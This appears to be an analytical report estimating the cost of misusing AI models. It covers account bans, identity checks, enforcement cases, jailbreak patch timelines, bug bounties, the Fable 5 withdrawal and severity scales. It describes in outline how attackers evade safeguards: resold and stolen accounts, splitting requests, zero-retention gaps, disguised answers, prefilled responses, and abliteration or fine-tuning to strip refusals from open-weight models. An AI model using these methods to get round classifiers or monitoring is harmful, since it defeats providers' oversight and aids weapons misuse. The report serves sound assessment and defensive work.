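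| Share of queries flagged | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $20 each | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 30% | 150 | $300 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| 60% | 300 | $600 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 90% | 450 | $900 | $9,000 | $90,000 |

If each query cost $0.05, the fees for the whole search would come to $500. Bans therefore add little to the total cost when accounts are cheap and detection is poor, but they make up nearly all of it when accounts are expensive. Once a provider flags 60% of the attempts, even a perfect classifier would raise the number of accounts needed only from 300 to 500, whereas raising the price of an account can increase the total cost without such a limit.

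Under the same assumptions, AISI's 660,000 queries would use up 19,800 accounts. At $20 each, the accounts would cost $396,000, compared with $330 in fees. The real cost could be very different, because nobody has published the flag rate and ban threshold that such an attacker would face.

The formula also assumes that the provider bans an account immediately after its twentieth flag. If the provider instead reviews flags once a day, and an account can send 1,000 queries between reviews, the attacker needs only 10 accounts instead of 300. If the provider links accounts, so that each ban also removes nine unused accounts from the attacker's stock, the total rises from 300 to 3,000.

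Bans also cost an attacker more during the search for a jailbreak than afterwards, because classifiers rarely flag requests that use a good one. If they flag only 2% of those requests, an account lasts for about 1,000 requests.

### What an identity check adds

Identity checks make an account harder to replace. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, photocopies or digital IDs. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Before these checks, an attacker could replace an account using a new email address. Now the attacker needs another ID and may need another person to take the selfie. A genuine ID also gives investigators a name.

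Most users are never asked to verify their identity. Anthropic asks when someone wants certain capabilities, during routine checks, or after signs of abuse such as reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans flagged accounts that don't pass. Targeted checks spare ordinary users the trouble, but they deter attackers only if they reach the attackers' accounts. If they stopped one in ten of the attacker's new accounts at sign-up, the attacker could abandon those and open about 333 accounts instead of 300, which would cost about $66 more at $2 an account.

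Criminals can also get through identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that obtained verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and tricked people into completing real checks so it could take over their verified sessions. Those were other companies' checks, so the case doesn't show how well Anthropic's would work. But it does suggest that verified accounts have a price on the criminal market, which an assessor would need to know to use the table above.

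### What enforcement has caught

Companies' reports on misuse give some idea of how long people keep their access before a ban. These are among the cases that Anthropic has published:

| Operation | How long it ran | Accounts | What the users got done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Start date not given; bans followed over ten days | Not given | A handful of successful intrusions among about 30 targets |
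| Researcher working on avian influenza | Several weeks | Not given; one researcher | Thousands of messages, mostly clerical help with planning and data |
| Reseller whose customers included an orthopoxvirus researcher | Days | One, shared by more than a dozen customers | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| French-speaking hacktivist | One month | Stolen access keys, number not given | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
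| Two linked Iranian surveillance units | Not given | 16 | Tools for identifying and profiling Iranians |
| Alibaba's copying of Claude's abilities | At least May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | More than 151 million exchanges |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it says they aren't typical. All of them were detected, so nobody can use them to estimate what share of misuse goes undetected. Some discoveries also depend on outsiders, as when a tip from a research project led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

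The clearest evidence of what bans achieve comes from five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Anthropic says these uses of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, but it doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. In the chikungunya case, it banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location. The platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

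The researcher in the avian influenza case was planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked that kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these two models helped only a little. In this case, the classifiers limited the harm for weeks before the account was banned.

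The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. One customer of the reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also did little to stop two researchers working on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to judge research on new compounds. Anthropic banned these two for using Claude from unsupported countries. When a provider can't tell what a user intends, it can more simply justify a ban under a rule about who may have an account.

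Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these investigations, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The two models' stronger safeguards may explain this, but so might the availability of models that are easier to misuse. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu, for instance, gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered the safeguards on those weaker.

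Total ban counts are less informative about serious misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million accounts banned for all kinds of violations between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts only the networks that the company disrupted and publicly reported, just over 40 between February 2024 and October 2025. According to OpenAI, one Russian-language operator in that period used proxies to manage several accounts while developing malware.

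### How attackers avoid the cost

Buying accounts in bulk lowers the price of each one. Commercial resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts and sell access through them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* mentions one network with more than 20,000 such accounts, about as many as AISI's attack required in the example above. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it. Alibaba's operators lost their entire first pool of accounts and quickly moved their traffic to a second.

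Resellers also spread the cost among their customers. If twelve people share an account that costs $200 to replace, each pays about $17. Because the provider sees all their unrelated requests coming from one account, it is harder to notice that one of the twelve keeps asking about viruses.

Stolen access can cost even less. Companies that build software on Claude use API keys, which are passwords for programs, and criminals search for keys left exposed. The thief's queries are billed to the owner and look like the owner's activity. The French-speaking hacktivist ran the whole month-long campaign this way. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account that owns the key would punish the victim, so the provider has to distinguish the thief's queries from the owner's or get the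 owner to cancel the key.

Other attackers reduce the share of their requests that get flagged. An Iranian malware developer using free accounts split projects into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread pieces of the work over several sessions. If 5% of requests were flagged instead of 60%, the attacker in the example would need 25 accounts instead of 300.

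Splitting the work between companies has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each provider sees only part of it. The chikungunya platform automatically sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude was likely to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI can reduce the problem by sharing information about the people they ban. Anthropic says it shared its findings on that platform with the other affected laboratories.

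Zero data retention, under which a provider agrees not to keep a business customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them, creates another gap. As of August 2026, OpenAI's safety checks on such traffic judged each interaction individually, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). An attacker with this access could still trigger a classifier, but the provider would have no stored conversations to search for a pattern. After Anthropic's bans in May, the chikungunya platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements.

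### What monitoring costs everyone else

Anthropic tried to close that gap in June 2026 by keeping all customers' prompts and answers on its most capable models for 30 days. By default its staff can't read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it. A tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Many businesses objected, especially those legally required to keep their clients' data confidential. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use, and that Anthropic relaxed it after less than three months. As of November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, thirty-day retention remains the default, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention. Real-time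 classifiers and account enforcement still apply to their traffic.

Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to monitor patterns of misuse without reading what customers write. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records can stay in the customer's cloud storage. Automated checks look for misuse over a rolling period and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can investigate. In its version, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide on enforcement. A customer who appeals can choose to share the content.

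These systems should work well against stolen keys, because an honest customer wants to know about the theft. They seem weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A reseller posing as a software company could ignore the warnings it received, and the provider would have to decide on a ban without seeing the conversations. An assessor should therefore ask whether the provider can act on an alert by itself, and how it chooses which customers get zero data retention.

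Mistaken bans also harm honest users. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. About 52,000 of those bans led to appeals, and Anthropic overturned 1,700, which is about 3% of those appealed and one in 850 of all bans. The true share of mistakes could be higher, because some people banned unfairly will open another account or go to a competitor instead of appealing.

A stricter threshold would ban more honest users. An honest user who sends 2,000 requests a month, of which the classifiers wrongly flag one in a thousand, would average two flags a month and almost never reach 20. If the provider banned accounts after five flags in a month, that user would have about a 5% chance of losing the account each month, assuming the false flags are independent. The attacker in the example would need 1,200 accounts instead of 300, which would cost an extra $1,800 at $2 each.

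## Estimating how long a jailbreak lasts before it is patched

A banned attacker loses an account, but the jailbreak still works from a new account until the developer patches it. The time until the patch determines how often the attacker has to pay to search for a new jailbreak.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding a jailbreak costs $2,000 and an attacker needs a working one throughout a 60-day project. If each jailbreak lasts 2 days, the attacker needs 30 of them, for a total of $60,000. If each lasts 20 days, the attacker needs three, for $6,000. In practice, the cost of each replacement probably varies. A small change may get the jailbreak working again if the patch blocks only its exact wording, but the attacker may have to start over if the patch fixes the underlying weakness. An assessor therefore needs to estimate both how long a jailbreak lasts and how much it costs to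 replace.

### From discovery to regression tests

A developer can't start patching a jailbreak until it learns that the jailbreak exists. It knows immediately if its own testers find the jailbreak, but if a criminal finds it, the developer may learn of it only by monitoring accounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives this as a reason for the company's 30-day data retention rule. Outside researchers can also report jailbreaks if the developer has a way to receive reports.

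The developer then reproduces the attack to confirm that it works and to see which part of the system failed. This can change the diagnosis. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a report that looked like a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers. The classifier had caught the harmful answer, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) reach the user afterwards, so retraining the classifier would not have helped.

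Trying to reproduce a reported jailbreak can also show that there is nothing to fix. Days after Claude Fable 5 came out, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic found that Fable 5 had not written some of the published answers, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Pliny had bypassed the model's refusals, but Anthropic said this did not disable the separate classifiers.

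After confirming a jailbreak, the developer rates its severity to decide how urgently to fix it. The fix is often a retrained classifier. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. To cover a new threat, staff edit the rules. A language model without safeguards then generates examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers, and software translates them, rephrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates further attacks. Anthropic trains the classifier on all of this material, so most of the work after the rule change is automatic.

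Before and after deploying a patch, the developer runs regression tests to check that old jailbreaks still fail and harmless requests still get answers. The second check can take a while. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested a new system on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the system classifies requests but doesn't block any. It would have refused 0.05% of the requests. A company releasing an emergency patch can't wait a month to measure its refusal rate, so it risks blocking more legitimate work.

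### Why blocking a prompt is faster than closing a weakness

Publishing a working prompt gives the developer the exact text to reproduce and a template for thousands of training examples. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on the launch version of Fable 5, and the trade outlet SC Media reports that none of them got the model to answer a single-exchange request about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences. But publication shortens a jailbreak's life only if the developer acts on it. FAR.AI built its universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly from public techniques.

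A jailbreak technique can keep working for months after a particular prompt that uses it has been patched. Anthropic's first classifiers checked the user's request and the model's answer separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this split. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that it could be understood only alongside the request. Anthropic could have blocked any particular disguise, but attackers would have had many others to try.

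Closing the weakness required a different design, in which one classifier reads the request and answer together. The first version used 50% more computing power than the old pair. To reduce this, Anthropic added a detector that needs very little computing power. It monitors the main model's internal signals and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger classifier. The finished system uses 3.5% of the computing power that the old pair used. The papers on the two designs were published about a year apart, and attackers could keep looking for new disguises until the replacement was in service.

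The disguises also made the model less accurate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other, a relative loss (or "jailbreak tax") of 34% and 56%. Anthropic saw the difference between the two as a sign that attackers could probably find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

No redesign is likely to end the problem. As CNAS explains, a classifier learns from examples to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. Better examples make it more accurate, but it will always misclassify some harmful requests as harmless.

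### How repeated testing hardened one system

Anthropic has tested these classifiers publicly and privately since 2024, and the results are the best available record of a developer repairing one kind of safeguard over several rounds.

The first round was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

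Anthropic opened a more practical version of the system to public testing in February 2025. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

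Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, so those five days are not an estimate of a jailbreak's lifetime. Anthropic says that in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and update the system when it found a vulnerability. The participants also had an automatic grader that showed them when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions.

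Later bounties compared successive designs. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. A universal jailbreak must do this for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
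| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the final version had been no better than the first in the table, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty finds none, since experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version, using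 automated tools and a lot of effort.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced the automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers, and in June its experts got single answers from Fable 5 within hours. The June attack targeted newer classifiers for cyber misuse, so it doesn't show that the January system for weapons questions had weakened. CNAS thinks the advantage shifts back and forth between attackers and defenders, and wants US agencies to meet model providers every month to track who is ahead.

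### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented patch of a jailbreak is also a very unusual one, because the government intervened before the developer had fixed anything.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected.

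On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a way to get information about cyberattacks that Fable 5's safeguards should have blocked. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, citing a national security threat but no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its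 users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Amazon's jailbreak therefore stopped working about a day after Amazon reported it, along with every legitimate use of the model.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

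The 99% figure applies to one technique as Amazon described it, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it. Repeated attempts could also still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic says such answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 attempts would also give its account monitoring many chances to detect the attack.

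### Two accounts of how serious it was

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's account, given the day after the shutdown by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards separating the public model from Mythos's full cyber abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

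There were also reports that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its later post adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

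Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so this evidence suggests an attacker could have gotten the same help from a downloaded copy, without jailbreaking Fable 5.

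Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's comparison is the most specific public evidence about the jailbreak's severity, and it favours the company, but it covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found. The government was worried about what else the same technique might get out of a model with Mythos's abilities. Testing weaker models on the flaws in the report can't show that. Someone would have to use the technique on harder targets and compare the results with those of other models.

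### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The trouble arose partly because the two sides had no agreed way to measure severity. Within weeks, CNAS proposed four axes on which the government should judge a jailbreak, and Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
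| How dangerous is the help the attacker gets? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many different tasks does the jailbreak work? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it last through long conversations and multi-step work? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort turns it into a real attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

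In Anthropic's version, the assessor adds up the scores on the four axes and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack as an example of CJS-4, and help with a standard exercise from security tutorials as an example of CJS-0. Assessors can raise the level set by the total if, for example, the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

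CNAS has no scoring formula, but its depth axis covers a factor that Anthropic's scale leaves out. That factor made a large difference in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Fable 5.

In Anthropic's scale, capability gain measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. A jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that does so today adds nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak of a closed model becomes less severe when an open-weight model matches that model's capabilities.

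Using this scale would not have ended the argument about Fable 5, but it does identify the disputed fact, which is whether the jailbreak unlocked anything that weaker models could not do. People can test this. If it did not, the capability gain was zero and Amazon's finding was a CJS-0. If it gave access to abilities that only Mythos had, the rating could have been high.

A jailbreak's severity rating affects how long it lasts by changing its priority in the developer's queue. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It sets no deadline for completing a fix at any severity level. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports directly, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test the attack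 on other companies' models. These tests would show whether a jailbreak patched by one company still works elsewhere.

### Why some jailbreaks never reach the developer

People who find jailbreaks may struggle to report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, that bounty programmes demand too much secrecy, and that companies grade the reports themselves by rules outsiders can't see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for several developers, and so has both direct experience of the problem and an interest in how companies treat outside testers.

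When Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement first. Anthropic's agreement barred them from disclosing even jailbreaks it had already fixed, unless it consented. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could help criminals, but they object to secrecy that continues after the fix and to terms that leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If the researcher stays silent, the jailbreak could keep working on the second company's model long after the first company has patched it.

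Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports both sides, since it trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks but needed a new design to deal with disguised answers. Even if repairs are slow, that is no reason to make reporting difficult. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and got no acknowledgement.

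SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Anthropic has partly addressed these complaints. It accepts reports from members of its weapons bounty at any time of year and gives them free access to a model for testing. After the Fable 5 shutdown, it also opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for reports made through this channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar channel for weapons-related jailbreaks.

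They also propose an independent clearing house, modelled on the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would notify all affected companies at once, give them a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish, and release figures on how long each company took. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre, though companies don't have to respond to them.

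### Measured times from report to fix

Very few developers have published the dates on which they received a jailbreak report and deployed a fix. OpenAI has described patching GPT-5.6 Sol between rounds of testing, for example, but not how long each patch took. The public record allows only a few rough measurements:

| Case | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | From Amazon's call to the shutdown of the model | About 1 day |
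| Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | From Amazon's call to the model's return with a new classifier | 20 days |
| Barton-Cooper's report to xAI | From the report to the article describing it, with no reply from staff | About 10 months |
| Anthropic's paired classifiers | From the paper on the first design to the paper on its replacement | About 1 year |

None of these figures cleanly measures how long a routine patch takes. The 20 days include negotiations with the government, so Anthropic may have had the classifier ready sooner. But its newest model was offline and senior staff were working on the problem almost daily, so a less urgent jailbreak could easily take longer to patch. xAI didn't answer for 10 months, but it could have patched the jailbreak in that time without telling anyone.

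An assessor can still use these figures to set a plausible range. A lifetime of a few days to three weeks seems reasonable for a jailbreak that someone has published or reported to a responsive developer. If an attacker keeps the jailbreak private and uses it sparingly, a cautious assessor should allow for many months, perhaps until the developer next redesigns its safeguards. In the 60-day example, such an attacker would pay the $2,000 only once.

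Developers could narrow this range by publishing, for each serious jailbreak, the date they learned of it, the date the patch reached all users, and how well the patch worked against variations the original reporter had not tried.

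## Measuring how fast safeguards can be removed from an open-weight model

Developers cannot patch a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded, so an attacker only has to remove its refusals once. Financial Times reporters did this in less than ten minutes, according to the newspaper's article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times. Removing refusals has become very cheap, and most of what an attacker still pays is the cost of running the model, which can be high for the largest ones.

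### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model gains most of its knowledge in a long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. Developers add refusal training later, using far fewer examples. Refusal training teaches the model when to decline but erases little of its knowledge, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to explain it.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several studies that support this view. One found that a common form of safety training taught a model to bypass its ability to write toxic text but did not remove that ability. Another found that about 3% of a model's weights were critical to safety, and that these were separate from the weights it needs for useful work.

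Attackers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further on examples of harmful requests being answered. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, reports that this worked on a version of DeepSeek R1 with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune. FAR.AI had earlier found that larger, more capable models can be more vulnerable to some of these attacks, so an assessor shouldn't assume that size protects a model.

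Attackers can also edit the weights directly, without training the model further. Arditi and colleagues, whose work Young describes, found that refusal in each of 13 chat models depended on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing that pattern largely stopped the refusals and left most other behaviour unchanged. People call this kind of editing "abliteration". Researchers disagree about whether a single pattern also explains refusal in newer models.

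A third weakness is that attackers can control how an answer begins without changing the weights. A model writes one word or word fragment at a time, based on all the text so far, and refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If an attacker writes a cooperative opening, the model tends to continue in the same way. This is a jailbreak rather than safeguard removal, but anyone running a private copy can use it freely, while the developer of a closed model can prevent users from writing the start of an answer.

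### How the cost fell

In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the refusal training of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version within the same budget. Volkov (2024) reports in *Badllama 3*, a later paper in the series, that removing the safeguards from the 13-billion-parameter model took tens of hours.

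Volkov then removed the safeguards from Llama 3. With standard methods and one rented graphics processor (GPU), the 8-billion-parameter model took 5 minutes and less than $0.50, and the 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. Newer methods reduced the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. On a free online service, the smaller model took half an hour.

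For a 70-billion-parameter model, the reported upper limit on cost therefore fell from $200 to $2.50 in about a year. These figures leave out some of the work, because Volkov reused two sets of question-and-answer pairs from the earlier papers, one of about 18,000 pairs and the other of about 5,000. A newcomer would have had to find or write them.

By 2026 the work also took much less skill. The Financial Times reporters used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about a lethal dose of poison. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the newspaper he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

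*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News, says that users need to give a tool only two lines of instructions to remove a model's safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this job once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. A laptop like that can handle only small models.

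| Year | Model | Time | Computing cost | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama 2 13B | Tens of hours | Under $200 | Volkov for the time, Gade and colleagues for the cost |
| 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 1 minute, or 5 with standard methods | Under $0.50 with standard methods | Volkov |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 30 minutes, or 45 with standard methods | Under $2.50 with standard methods | Volkov |
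| 2026 | Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes | Not given | Financial Times, from its own test |
| 2026 | Gemma 4 | Within 90 minutes of release | Not given | Weidmann, about his own work |

The time for Gemma 4 is counted from the model's release, so it measures how soon an altered version existed, not how long the editing took. The closest comparison is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Volkov says a high-quality altered version of that model took 20 days to appear publicly in 2024. An attacker who relies on someone else to alter the model may now have to wait hours instead of weeks, at least for a popular model.

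### A fast removal may be incomplete

These times don't measure how thoroughly the refusals were removed. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. Young edited them all with Weidmann's tool, using several methods, and then gave them 972 harmful requests that had not been used in the editing. Another model classified each answer as a refusal or not.

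Newer models were not consistently harder to alter. With the older methods, which suppress one or a few patterns of internal activity, the change in the refusal rate after editing, from the older release to the newer one, ranged from a drop of 1 percentage point to a rise of 37. With a newer method, which adjusts the weights more freely, it ranged from a drop of 26 points to a rise of 34. The result depended on the pair of models, the method and the limit Young set on how much an edit could change the model.

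One edit of Gemma 4 left it refusing more often than the original. Weidmann's tool might well have done better with other settings, because Young allowed it only 100 tries per edit, while an attacker can keep trying and can accept bigger changes to the model. Young also ran the newer method only once per model in the main comparison, so the individual results are uncertain.

People who alter models can also overestimate their success, because their tools usually count refusals by searching for typical phrases, and an answer can avoid those phrases and still be evasive or useless. In an informal comparison Young cites, this method found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. In Young's own experiment, the two counts agreed on average but differed by about 7 percentage points for a typical model. An assessor therefore shouldn't rely on an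 uploader's claim that a model never refuses.

### FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek and Kimi

An attacker may not need to change the weights. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The testers then tried three attacks, which succeeded on 98 to 100% of requests in every domain.

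The easiest jailbreak took about 15 minutes and worked every time. Someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new one unchanged. Another attack, in which the testers falsely claimed special authority, took about 45 minutes to develop. A third, in which they wrote the opening of the model's answer, took 150 minutes. Both of these succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

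The team ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own service. The jailbreak was already public, and the company could have blocked it there but evidently hadn't.

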